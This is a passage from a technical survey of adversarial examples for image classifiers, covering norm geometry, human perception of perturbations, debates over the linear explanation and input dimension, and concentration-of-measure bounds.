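This is why random noise rarely fools a model. Suppose that the correct class of a CIFAR-10 image leads by 3 points and that the lead depends linearly on the input. If the sign step reduces the lead by 10, the attack succeeds. Random signs with the same ε would typically move the lead by 0.23, up or down, so erasing it would require a result 13 standard deviations from the average.

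Random noise can also make a classifier mislabel an image if it is large enough. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated the size needed in *Robustness of classifiers*. Let r be the L2 distance from an image to a flat decision boundary. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary needs a length of r to reach it. A random unit vector in n dimensions has a component of only about 1/√n towards the boundary, so random noise needs a length of about r√n. For the ImageNet networks they tested, √n is nearly 400. The random noise that made one of these networks label a cauliflower an artichoke is plainly visible, while the worst-case perturbation is not.

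Fawzi and colleagues also proved a result for partly informed attackers, who can choose the best direction only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The required length then falls to about r√(n/m). If m is 1% of n, that is only ten times the worst-case length. They checked the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images for each. For m between n/100 and n/4, the average measured lengths were within 10% of the prediction.

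For networks with curved boundaries, the proof requires the boundary between any two neighbouring classes to be nearly flat, and this requirement gets stricter as m shrinks. The close match is therefore indirect evidence that the boundaries are fairly flat near the images. The evidence is weaker for a single random direction, because the measurements stop at m = n/100 and the theorem's upper and lower bounds are furthest apart when m = 1.

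### The box around an image

A max-norm budget of ε allows every point in a box centred on the image, with sides of length 2ε. The closest points on the box's surface are the centres of its faces, which an attacker reaches by changing one value by ε, so the largest L2 ball that fits inside the box has radius ε. At the corners, all n values have changed by ε, and the L2 distance from the image is ε√n. In two dimensions, a corner is 1.4 times as far from the image as the centre of a face. It is 55 times as far for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 times as far for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

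A full sign step lands on one of these corners. A random corner is typically only ε closer to a flat boundary than the original image, or ε further from it. An attacker could get equally close by moving straight toward the boundary within the small ball.

The L2 ball of radius ε fills very little of the L∞ box of the same radius. In ten dimensions it takes up 0.25% of the box's volume, and for images its share is practically zero. With ε = 8/255, a point drawn uniformly from the box around a CIFAR-10 image lies at an L2 distance of about 1.0 from the image, while the ball's radius is 0.031.

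A guarantee in one norm therefore gives only a weak guarantee in the other. A proof that no L2 change up to R can fool a classifier covers max-norm changes only up to R/√n. On CIFAR-10, a guarantee for an L2 budget of 0.5 covers a max-norm budget of 2.3/255. In the other direction, a guarantee for a max-norm budget of 8/255 covers L2 changes only up to 0.031. Measured robustness carries over much better than these worst-case bounds. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, networks trained against one norm were also harder to attack in the other. They attribute this to the gradient norms being proportional, so training that shrinks one also shrinks the other.

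### What people notice

These calculations don't show which norm best matches what people see. Goodfellow and colleagues justified the max norm by sensor precision, but that argument covers only changes smaller than one brightness level. In the lecture slides *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) adds an argument that also applies to larger perturbations, which is that a good measure of distance should put a noisy copy of an image closer to the original than an image of a different class. The slides show a 7 and a 9 from MNIST that are 3.21 apart in L2 norm and 19.9 apart in L1 norm. An FGSM perturbation with ε = 0.25 is much larger in both norms, at 7.0 and 196, yet people can still read the digit. In the max norm, the perturbed digit is closer to the original than the digit from the other class is, at 0.25 compared with 0.996.

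No classifier can be robust at an L2 budget of 1.61 on both digits in this pair, because the image halfway between them lies 1.6 from each and a classifier can give it only one label. Goodfellow notes, however, that the example of noise on every pixel favours the max norm, and that other examples favour the L1 norm or a count of changed pixels.

Tanay and Griffin compare changing a single corner pixel with changing the whole image, and find that the L2 norms of the two perturbations differ by a factor of √n. They nonetheless consider the choice of norm "a fairly technical point of little importance in practice", except that it determines the direction of the attack.

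Experiments with people have since shown that no norm of this kind matches human perception well. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) showed volunteers photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and let them strengthen a perturbation step by step until they could just notice it. They used ten patterns of change, including those of FGSM and PGD, and analysed the answers of the 42 people who passed their attention checks. If people judged by a particular norm, all the just-noticeable changes to one photograph would be about the same size in that norm.

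Participants did not notice different patterns at the same norm. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to a large central square at 12 levels out of 255 but needed 35 levels for a small rectangle, which is evidence against the max norm. On the panda, the median L1 norm at which participants noticed the change was 1,068,581 for the FGSM pattern and 8,928 for 96 pixels scattered at random. Another comparison is evidence against every p-norm. Sen and colleagues changed the red values of 288 pixels in the cat photograph, either at random places or around the eyes. For the same number of levels, the two patterns have the same norm for every p, but the median participant noticed the change at 62 levels when the pixels were at random places and at 37 when they were around the eyes.

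The L1 figure for FGSM on the panda is about 4 levels per input value. When every value instead moved towards mid-grey, which lowers the contrast, the median participant needed 9.5 levels to notice the change. Both patterns change almost every value by the same amount, so the difference must come from how the changes are arranged. The 3-norm (the cube root of the sum of cubed absolute changes) fit best overall but still left considerable scatter. Participants could also look back at the original picture, which someone checking images in real use often can't do.

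Measures designed to reflect perception have a mixed record. *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also collected human ratings, rejected the p-norms, and recommended objective image-quality measures. But when Sen and colleagues tested the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the best-known such measures, it failed as well. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) reports that when twenty people picked the altered images closest to an original, their rankings differed from those given by the L1 norm.

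In a larger study, *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) asked 330 people whether photographs of birds, at 224 by 224 pixels, had been altered. The participants usually missed the smallest changes, but recognised most altered images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. They had seen examples beforehand, so casual viewers would probably notice less. The threshold of about 4 levels agrees with the FGSM result on the panda. So on photographs of this size, robust accuracy at the common budget of 8/255 measures resistance to changes that an alert person can often see.

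Whether people notice a perturbation also depends on the attack. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) compared four attacks on models that take both images and text, all with a max-norm budget of 16 out of 255. Ten people each saw 40 altered images and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% from each of the two least visible ones. Since everyone had to choose half, these figures rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice them. In a separate test that mixed altered and clean images, participants recognised as altered 42% of the images from one of the less visible attacks at a budget of 16, and 27.4% at 8, far below the rate for the bird photographs.

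Computed measures also vary across images at a fixed budget. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports an average SSIM (1 means identical) of 0.85 at 8/255, 0.63 at 16/255 and 0.47 at 32/255. The standard deviation across images is about 0.13 at each of the two larger budgets. The benchmark's documentation therefore does not call the perturbations imperceptible.

The mismatch can also be far larger than a few brightness levels. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) points out that a slight shift or rotation is almost invisible but can be huge in any p-norm. Where a black area meets a white one, shifting the image by a single pixel produces a perturbation with a max norm of 1. Conversely, removing a few important edges can change what a person sees even when the perturbation has a small norm.

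Simon-Gabriel and colleagues treat finding a faithful measure of perception as a separate project. They chose the ratio of image to perturbation because it corresponds to a physical ratio of power, and they ask only that it be right to an order of magnitude. That seems reasonable for dense perturbations like those of FGSM. The two whole-image patterns on the panda differed by a factor of about 2.4 in how soon people noticed them, whereas the factor √n that separates worst-case from random changes is over 500 at that image size.

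## The linear explanation and the argument over dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that tiny changes can fool a classifier because an image has so many pixels to change. They first made the argument for a single linear unit, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results to get an activation, w·x. Tanay and Griffin accept the arithmetic but dispute the conclusion about dimension.

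### The argument for one linear unit

The argument starts from the point about sensor precision: if the classes are well separated, changes too small for the camera to record should not matter. A linear unit responds to them anyway. Its activation for a perturbed input splits exactly into two parts:

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The sign step, η = ε sign(w), makes the second part as large as possible, at ε‖w‖₁. If m is the mean absolute weight, this comes to

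largest shift = εmn

The budget ε limits each pixel separately, so it doesn't depend on the size of the image, but the shift is proportional to n. With m = 0.05 and ε = 1/255, the shift is 0.15 for a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels and 29.5 for a colour image of 224 by 224. In both images, each value changes by one brightness level. Goodfellow and colleagues conclude that even a simple linear model can have adversarial examples if its input has enough dimensions.

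"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" calls the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding messages in ordinary-looking pictures. A linear unit responds only to the part of the image that lines up with its weights. A faint pattern that matches the sign of the weight at every pixel can therefore change the activation far more than a bright pattern that doesn't line up with the weights, which adds nothing.

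The comparison between the two image sizes holds m fixed, but in practice m usually shrinks as n grows. Engineers start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that the shift then grows like √n instead of n. Neither growth rate alone determines whether the attack works, because the shift must exceed the distance between the activation and the threshold that separates the classes. Doubling every weight and the threshold doubles both the shift and this distance, and leaves every label unchanged. We therefore also need to know how the distance grows with n.

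### The objection that the activation grows too

This is where Tanay and Griffin object. The activation w·x is also a sum over n inputs, so it equals n times the average of the products wᵢxᵢ. Dividing the shift by the activation gives

εmn / (w·x) = εm / (average of wᵢxᵢ)

and n cancels. An image with a hundred times as many pixels gives the attacker a shift a hundred times as large, but the activation to overcome is a hundred times as large too.

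Tanay and Griffin add the condition that the distributions of weights and pixel values stay the same as the image grows. The condition must also cover how the weights relate to the pixels. If the signs of the weights were unrelated to the pattern in the image, the products of weights and pixels would mostly cancel, and their average would shrink as n grew.

Dividing the shift by the whole activation can also be misleading, because part of the activation may be common to both classes. Suppose one class has activations near 1,000 and the other near 1,002, with the threshold at 1,001. A shift of just over 1 then changes the label, though it is only 0.1% of the activation. The attacker has to overcome the class signal, meaning the activation's distance from the threshold.

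### Enlarged digits

Tanay and Griffin tested this objection by enlarging images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which raised n from 784 to 40,000. They filled in the new pixels by linear interpolation and added random noise of up to 0.05 to every pixel at both sizes. At each size, they then trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to leave a wide gap between two classes. Both SVMs misclassified 2.7% of the digits, and their weights looked almost the same when displayed as images.

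The L2 norm needed to fool the SVM on 99% of the digits grew almost exactly in proportion to √n, so the change per pixel stayed at about 0.16. If the class signal had stayed the same while the shift grew 51-fold, the change needed per pixel would have fallen to a fiftieth of its original size.

So a large n does not by itself make a linear classifier easier to fool. But interpolation favours this result, because the new pixels nearly repeat their neighbours and the class signal therefore grows in step with n by construction. A sharper photograph would also contain new detail.

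*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) enlarges MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b by b block of identical pixels. It proves that the L2 budget at which all classifiers, linear or not, become fragile is exactly b times larger for the enlarged digits. The budget must grow at least b-fold because a classifier for the large images can average each block and pass the result to a classifier for the small ones. Averaging shrinks the L2 norm of any perturbation at least b-fold, so if the classifier for the small images withstands a budget of ε, the one for the large images withstands bε. The L2 norm of the image also grows b-fold, so the budget stays the same relative to the image's norm.

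Shafahi and colleagues found that networks with ordinary training were far easier to fool on the enlarged digits, even though the theorem guarantees that equally robust classifiers exist. With adversarial training, the perturbation size a network could withstand doubled each time the side of the image doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels, as the theorem predicts. They therefore attribute the ordinary networks' extra fragility to the training process.

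They also compared two datasets with almost the same n: CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values, and MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, with 3,136. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Part of the difference in robustness between MNIST and photographs may therefore come from the greater variety of the photographs rather than from their higher dimension.

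### A linear classifier without adversarial examples

Tanay and Griffin also built a problem in which a linear classifier has a large n and no adversarial examples. Every image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. They trained a linear SVM on 5,000 images of each class, and it classified new images perfectly. Its weights were close to zero on the left and nearly equal on the right.

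The εmn formula also applies to this classifier. If the 5,000 weights on the right are all 1, the activation is 0 for a black half and 5,000 for a white one, with the threshold at 2,500. The largest shift is 5,000ε, so the attacker needs an ε above 0.5 to cross the threshold. At 0.5 the right half is mid-grey, and a person couldn't tell which class the image belongs to either. At ε = 1 the image is a genuine member of the other class.

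This refutes the strong form of the linear explanation. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is enough to cause adversarial examples, but Tanay and Griffin's linear classifier has 10,000 inputs and no adversarial examples. It does not refute Goodfellow and colleagues' more careful statement that a linear model *can* have adversarial examples if n is large enough. Tanay and Griffin admit that their problem is very artificial, but they object that the linear explanation gives no way to tell in advance which classes of images will be affected.

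The black and white halves also show that an adversarial example must cross the classifier's boundary without crossing the true one. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) works out the conditions for this when the true labels also follow a linear rule. Small perturbations can cross the classifier's boundary when |w·x| is much smaller than the L2 norm of w. They preserve the true label if the input is further from the true boundary than from the classifier's, or if the two boundaries differ enough in direction. In Tanay and Griffin's problem the two boundaries coincide, so any perturbation that changes the predicted class also changes the true class.

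High dimension isn't necessary for adversarial examples either, as Tanay and Griffin (2018), in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, argue with images that have only two values. Put one class at the point (−1, 0) and the other at (1, 0), and let the classifier's weights be (cos θ, sin θ). For any angle θ below 90 degrees, the classifier gets both points right. At θ = 0 each point is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. At 89 degrees the distance is only 0.017, so a tiny change is enough to fool the classifier. More generally, for two classes of equal size, the average distance to a linear boundary, with misclassified images counting as negative, is

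½ × (distance between the class means) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the weights and the line joining the two means. The formula has no separate term for n. A boundary can tilt towards the data in this way when the classifier overfits a few noisy training images.

With two inputs, though, random noise slightly larger than 0.017 would also often cross the tilted boundary. Real classifiers withstand random noise many times larger than an adversarial perturbation, and that does require a large n. Dimension can therefore explain why random noise must be so much larger than a deliberate change to cross the boundary, even where it does not explain how close the boundary is.

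### What perturbations of digits look like

Goodfellow and colleagues counted the failure of logistic regression on 3s and 7s as support for the linear explanation, because a linear model had the same weakness as a deep network. Tanay and Griffin doubt that the weakness is the same, because the perturbation of the panda that fooled GoogLeNet is invisible, while the one that fools logistic regression is easy to see. Enlarging the digits to 200 by 200 pixels did not make their perturbations less visible, so image size can't explain the difference.

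The two perturbations also differ in texture. GoogLeNet's is fine-grained and looks like noise, while the weights of the digit classifiers form broad, smooth regions. Tanay and Griffin show that these weights resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, so an attack on a 3 removes some of what makes it a 3 and adds some of what would make it a 7. They find it unsurprising that such an attack works.

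Goodfellow and colleagues had said that a person would not connect the perturbation with the difference between the two digits. Part of their disagreement with Tanay and Griffin may come from the sign function. Tanay and Griffin look at the weights themselves, where the important strokes stand out. FGSM adds only the signs of the weights, so a pixel with a negligible weight changes as much as one in the middle of a stroke, which obscures the shape of the digit.

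The objection is sound with respect to perturbation size. A linear classifier that fails at ε = 0.25 is weak evidence about networks that fail when each pixel changes by about one brightness level. But linearity may still be why those networks fail, because a network can be nearly linear around an image and have weights that detect much fainter patterns than a digit classifier does.

### When more inputs make a classifier easier to fool

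Much of the argument depends on how the activation grows with the dimension n, and the two sides make different assumptions about this. For a linear unit whose weights are all +1 or −1 (so m = 1), with a threshold at zero and a perturbation budget of ε = 0.01, the largest shift in activation is 0.01n.

| n | Largest shift | Activation if it grows like √n | Shift ÷ activation | Activation if it is 0.5n | Shift ÷ activation |
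|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02 |

If the activation grows like √n, the attack removes a tenth of it at n = 100 and all of it at n = 10,000, and the budget needed to reach the threshold falls from 0.1 to 0.01. If the activation is 0.5n, the attack removes 2% of it at both sizes, and the required budget stays at 0.5 for any n.

Higher dimension therefore hurts a linear classifier when the class signal grows more slowly with the number of inputs, n, than the perturbation's effect does. If the typical weight size stays fixed, the perturbation's effect grows in proportion to n, because the attacker chooses the sign of every change. The class signal grows as fast only if new inputs are, on average, as informative as the old ones.

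### Many weak inputs

A signal that grows like √n can support a very accurate classifier. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes data with many inputs that each carry a little information about the class. Each of these weak inputs follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +μ in one class and −μ in the other. A linear classifier averages the weak inputs and predicts the class from the sign of the average.

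Averaging n such inputs reduces the noise to 1/√n. If μ = 3/√n, the average lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts each input by 2μ moves the average to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls below 1%.

| Number of weak inputs | μ | Typical sum of the inputs | Accuracy without attack | Shift per input for accuracy below 1% |
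|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | over 99% | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 300 | over 99% | 0.06 |

The two classifiers are equally accurate, but fooling the one with 10,000 inputs takes a tenth as much change per input as fooling the other. That change is 6% of the input's random variation.

A small shift is enough here only because each input gets weaker as the number of inputs grows. If μ stayed at 0.3, a classifier with 10,000 inputs would be almost perfect, and the attacker would still have to shift each input by about 0.3 to bring the average to zero. The data of Tsipras and colleagues also contain one strong input, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time. A classifier that used only this input would keep its 95% accuracy under any budget below 1. The attack on the accurate classifier works because it relies on the weak inputs.

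People can also overlook a weak signal when a more obvious one is present. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, imagine square images that contain either one vertical line or one horizontal line. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount *a* in the vertical class and darker by *a* in the horizontal class. A person would tell the classes apart by the direction of the line. No linear classifier can do that, but one that adds up all the pixels detects the difference in brightness and classifies every image correctly.

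Changing each pixel by a in the right direction moves an image to this classifier's decision boundary. The change has an L2 norm of a√n, where n is the number of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues prove that no linear classifier with perfect accuracy on these images has a larger average distance from the images to its boundary. For images of 100 by 100 pixels and a = 0.01, that distance is 1, while the images have an L2 norm of about 10. A second-degree polynomial classifier can represent the direction of the line, at least in the smallest case of two by two pixels, and fooling it requires a change that clearly alters the line.

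This example separates how faint the signal is from how many pixels there are. If a stays at 0.01, the classifier is equally fragile per pixel at every image size. If a falls as 1/√n, the classifier is more fragile on larger images, as with the weak inputs of Tsipras and colleagues.

Tsipras and colleagues found signs of the same thing in MNIST. A linear classifier with ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly correlated with the label. When they trained it on the strongly correlated pixels alone, it became robust without adversarial training. As they added the weakly correlated pixels back, accuracy on unaltered digits rose and robustness fell.

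### What stays fixed as the inputs multiply

Whether vulnerability grows with n also depends on how the inputs scale relative to ε. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) shows this for linear models that predict a number y instead of a class. In one example, y has a standard deviation of 1, and each of n inputs equals y/√n plus independent noise with standard deviation 1/√n. The best simple predictor gives every input a weight of 1/√n. Its average squared error is 1/n, so it improves as n grows.

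The model gets steadily worse under attack as the dimension n grows. Its weights add up to √n, so a perturbation of max norm ε can move the prediction by ε√n. With ε = 0.1, that shift is 1 for n = 100 and 10 for n = 10,000. Over the same range, the squared error without an attack falls from 0.01 to 0.0001.

Multiplying each input by √n and dividing each weight by √n leaves the predictions unchanged, but the weights now add up to 1, so a budget of 0.1 moves the prediction by 0.1 whatever n is. As Ribeiro and Schön explain, rescaling changes the size of the perturbation relative to the inputs. In the original version, the input's typical L2 norm stays constant, so each value shrinks as n grows while ε does not. Pixels run from 0 to 1 at every resolution, so the rescaled version is the better guide to what happens when someone adds more equally informative pixels.

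The choice of norm has a similar effect. In another of their models, the inputs are noisy readings of a few hidden variables. Adding inputs lowers the error on new data and makes the predictor less vulnerable to L2 attacks but more vulnerable to max-norm attacks. These trends are compatible because a fixed L2 budget, spread over more inputs, allows a smaller change to each one.

For photographs, n alone does not determine how fast the class signal grows. Broad shapes cover more pixels at higher resolution, so the signal would grow in proportion to n for a classifier that relied on them, but it might not for one that relied on fine texture. Experiments with deep networks mostly show robustness falling as inputs grow, although *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that it also got worse when inputs were very small, under all but one of the attacks tried.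 Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found in 2026 that networks trained on larger versions of the same images were easier to fool, but leave open whether the cause is the networks' architecture or high-dimensional geometry combined with the nature of the images.

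## Whether deep networks become more vulnerable as inputs grow

Adding pixels makes a linear classifier easier to fool only if its class signal grows more slowly than the attacker's effect on the activation. Researchers have argued in two separate ways that this happens in deep networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attribute it to weight initialization. Others attribute it to the data, because almost every point in a high-dimensional space can lie close to the edge of its class.

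### One unit with random weights

Before training, engineers usually draw the weights of a unit with n inputs at random, with mean zero and a variance proportional to 1/n, so that signals neither shrink nor grow too much as they pass through a deep network. If the variance is exactly 1/n and the root-mean-square pixel value is 0.5, the typical magnitude of the activation w·x is also 0.5, whatever the image size.

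Weights with variance 1/n have a typical size of 1/√n, so the absolute values of n weights sum to about n × 1/√n = √n, or 0.8√n if the weights are Gaussian. A sign step shifts the activation by ε times this sum. The table lists the shift for ε = 8/255.

| n | Average absolute weight | Largest shift | Typical activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | 0.028 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 3,072 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| 150,528 | 0.002 | 9.7 | 0.5 |

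Random weights are unrelated to the image, so most of the products wᵢxᵢ cancel in the activation, while the attacker's changes all add together.

The damage grows at the same rate for any p-norm, provided the perturbation budget follows the usual conversion between norms, ε n^(1/p). If the gradient entries have typical size a, the dual norm of the gradient is about a n^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Multiplying this by the budget gives damage of about εan. To keep the damage constant as images grow, a would have to shrink like 1/n, but with standard initial weights it shrinks only like 1/√n, so the damage grows like √n.

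### From one unit to a deep network

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the same √n growth for deep networks of ReLU units, under these assumptions:

- Each ReLU outputs zero for half of its inputs, independently of the weights.
- The units form layers, and no path from input to output crosses a layer twice.
- Each weight has mean zero and variance 2/d, where d is the number of inputs to its unit. The 2 makes up for the half that the ReLU removes.
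- Weights in different layers are independent, and weights that lead out of the same unit or input value are uncorrelated.
- Every input value reaches the output through the same mix of unit sizes. This is exactly true of fully connected networks and nearly true of convolutional ones, where pixels at the border have fewer connections.

By the chain rule, the derivative of a logit with respect to one input value is a sum over all paths from that value to the logit. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU on it is off. When we average the square of this sum, the products of different paths vanish, because the two weights where the paths split are uncorrelated and have mean zero. Only the squares of single paths remain, and each unit on a path contributes a factor of (2/d) × ½ = 1/d.

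In a network with n inputs and two hidden layers of h₁ and h₂ units, h₁h₂ paths lead from each input value to a given logit. Each path contributes 1/(n h₁ h₂) to the average square of the logit's derivative with respect to that input. The total is 1/n, so the derivative has a typical size of 1/√n. The layer widths cancel, as they would in a deeper network. Each logit's gradient therefore has an L2 norm of about 1 for any n, and an L1 norm that grows like √n. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is a weighted sum of logit gradients, with weights that depend only on the predicted probabilities, so its L1 norm also grows like √n.

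This growth also occurs with convolutional layers, even those with strides (skipping positions to shrink the image). Average pooling, which replaces a block of values with their mean, is an exception. Its weights are fixed at 1/d, smaller than the random weights of typical size 1/√d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that a network which shrinks the image to a single pixel by average pooling alone would lose the dependence on n. In their tests on CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were harder to fool than networks with strides or max pooling, but the gain was smaller than predicted. Training had made their gradients about ten times larger than at the start. The theorem also does not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

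The theorem applies to networks with random weights, which can't yet classify inputs, so it does not by itself explain why trained networks are fragile. The explanation also depends on how much of the initial gradient remains after training.

### CIFAR-10 at four sizes

To test whether larger inputs make networks more vulnerable, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged the 32 by 32 images of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which raised the input dimension n from 3,072 to as many as 196,608. They trained a separate convolutional network for each image size and each strength of adversarial training. All the networks had the same number of parameters, and on larger images they spread out the convolution filters so that each filter still covered the same part of the picture.

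After ordinary training, the average L1 norm of the loss gradient on test images still grew in proportion to √n, and the networks became easier to fool. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every input size. The attack was PGD with a budget of 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one 8-bit brightness level. First-order approximations are most accurate for such small changes, so the test conditions favour the theory, and the result is weaker evidence about larger budgets like 8/255.

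Adversarial training on PGD examples weakened the trend, and strong enough training removed it. Weaker training barely reduced accuracy, but accuracy began to fall more noticeably at about the training strength where the dependence on n disappeared. For a given accuracy, the robustly trained networks were about equally vulnerable at all four image sizes, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 by 32.

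Enlarging images by copying pixels adds no information, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested photographs shrunk from larger originals. They took about 80,000 ImageNet photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, sorted them into 12 broad classes and reduced them to several smaller sizes. Networks with ordinary training again became more vulnerable as image size grew. With PGD training, however, the full-size photographs gave a better combination of accuracy and robustness than the shrunken ones. Real detail can therefore help a network resist attack if the network is trained for robustness.

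On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, the trend appeared only on images the network had not trained on. Gradient norms on the training images fell during training and stopped depending on n, while those on test images rose and still grew like √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to their initial gradients. Part of the gap may arise simply because the loss gradient shrinks towards zero when a network is almost certain of the right answer, and networks are usually more certain about images they have trained on.

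### Weights that training leaves alone

Tanay and Griffin saw no such trend with a linear classifier. When they enlarged images of digits, the attack needed the same change per pixel as before. Their enlargement also added almost no information, so the difference must come from how the two kinds of classifier set their weights.

Suppose we replace each pixel with a 2 by 2 block of copies. A linear unit then has four weights for each original pixel. The four inputs are identical, so each training step adds the same amount to all four weights and preserves the differences between their random initial values. These differences don't affect the unit's response to enlarged images, which depends only on the sum of the four weights. But an attacker can change each of the four pixels separately, so the sign step changes the unit's output in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values.

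With larger blocks, the learned part of the weights spreads over more copies, but its total effect stays the same. The random part has a typical size of 1/√n at each of the n inputs, so the attacker's gain from it grows like √n. Unless something removes the random part, this √n growth remains after training, even in a linear classifier.

An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, does remove it. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero, and fitting the data counteracts this pull only for the part that the four weights share. A linear SVM has such a penalty built in, which is probably why the digit classifiers did not become more fragile. The noise that Tanay and Griffin added to every pixel would also have tended to shrink useless weights.

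Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove a version of this for neural networks. Their data lie in a flat subspace that leaves ℓ of the n directions unused. The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU units, and gradient descent trains only the weights into that layer. Their components in the unused directions keep their initial values. If k of the hidden units are active for an image, then with high probability the part of the gradient that points in unused directions has an L2 norm of at least

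√(kℓ / 2mn)

When CIFAR-10 images are enlarged to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, 63 of every 64 input directions are unused. If half the hidden units are active, the bound is about 0.5.

A large gradient doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, so Melamed and colleagues also construct one. The perturbation lies entirely in unused directions, and the same one works on many images. Its L2 norm is at most a constant times the network's output when a fixed share of the relevant units is active and a fixed share of the directions is unused. Training hardly increases the output beyond about (log n)², because the loss gradient is negligible by then. For images near the decision boundary, the perturbation's norm therefore grows much more slowly than the image's norm, which grows like √n. The proof needs many more unused directions than hidden units. On the enlarged CIFAR-10 images, it would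 cover a network with about 250 hidden units, which is small by modern standards.

Ordinary photographs lie fairly close to a flat subspace. Melamed and colleagues report that 95% of the variance lies in 216 of 3,072 directions for CIFAR-10 and 153 of 784 for MNIST. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) argue similarly that when data lie on a curved surface, a boundary can separate them well and still be wrong just off the surface, and there are many directions off it. The important quantity is then the share of directions the data leave unused, rather than n itself. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) also uses a ratio, the number of dimensions in which the attacker may move divided by n.

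If leftover random weights cause the trend, weight decay (the L2 penalty) should stop it in neural networks too. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*. All the networks in the enlarged CIFAR-10 experiment used batch normalisation, which speeds up training by rescaling each unit's activations to a standard mean and spread across a small batch of images. Galloway and colleagues suspected that batch normalisation had distorted the result. They trained networks with two hidden layers on enlarged MNIST digits and attacked them with the basic iterative method at ε = 0.1, on pixels rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. The table gives accuracy under attack.

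| Training | 28 by 28 | 56 by 56 | 84 by 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither method | 66.7% | 53.2% | 47.6% |
| Batch normalisation | 22.9% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Weight decay | not reported | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Both methods | not reported | 66.2% | 65.1% |

Galloway and colleagues conclude that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension. Their figures support this, but suggest that vulnerability grew with image size more because weight decay was missing than because of batch normalisation. Batch normalisation made the networks much more fragile at every size. But accuracy under attack fell as size increased in networks trained without weight decay, whether or not they used batch normalisation. With weight decay, it barely changed in either case. Weight decay also lowered accuracy on clean 84 by 84 digits from 98.3% to 97.0% in the networks without batch normalisation. Galloway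 and colleagues tuned its strength separately for each image size, so a fixed setting might not work as well.

### Concentration of measure

The second argument applies to any classifier, regardless of training method. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that if a set takes up a sizable share of a high-dimensional space, almost all the rest of the space lies close to it.

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), including Goodfellow, trained classifiers to decide which of two concentric spheres a point came from, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. With n = 500, a ReLU network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million test points. But a version of PGD that stayed on the sphere found mistakes at an average L2 distance of only 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while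 the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack found no errors when n was below 100, though some may have existed.

Gilmer and colleagues then prove a limit for every classifier on these data. If it misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. To keep the mistakes as far as possible from everything else, a classifier would gather them all in a cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so nearly all the surface lies close to the equator. A cap that covers 1% of the surface must start just 2.33/√n above the equator, which is 0.10 for n = 500. An error rate of one in ten million would allow an average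 distance of about 0.23, so the network's 0.18 was not far from the best possible.

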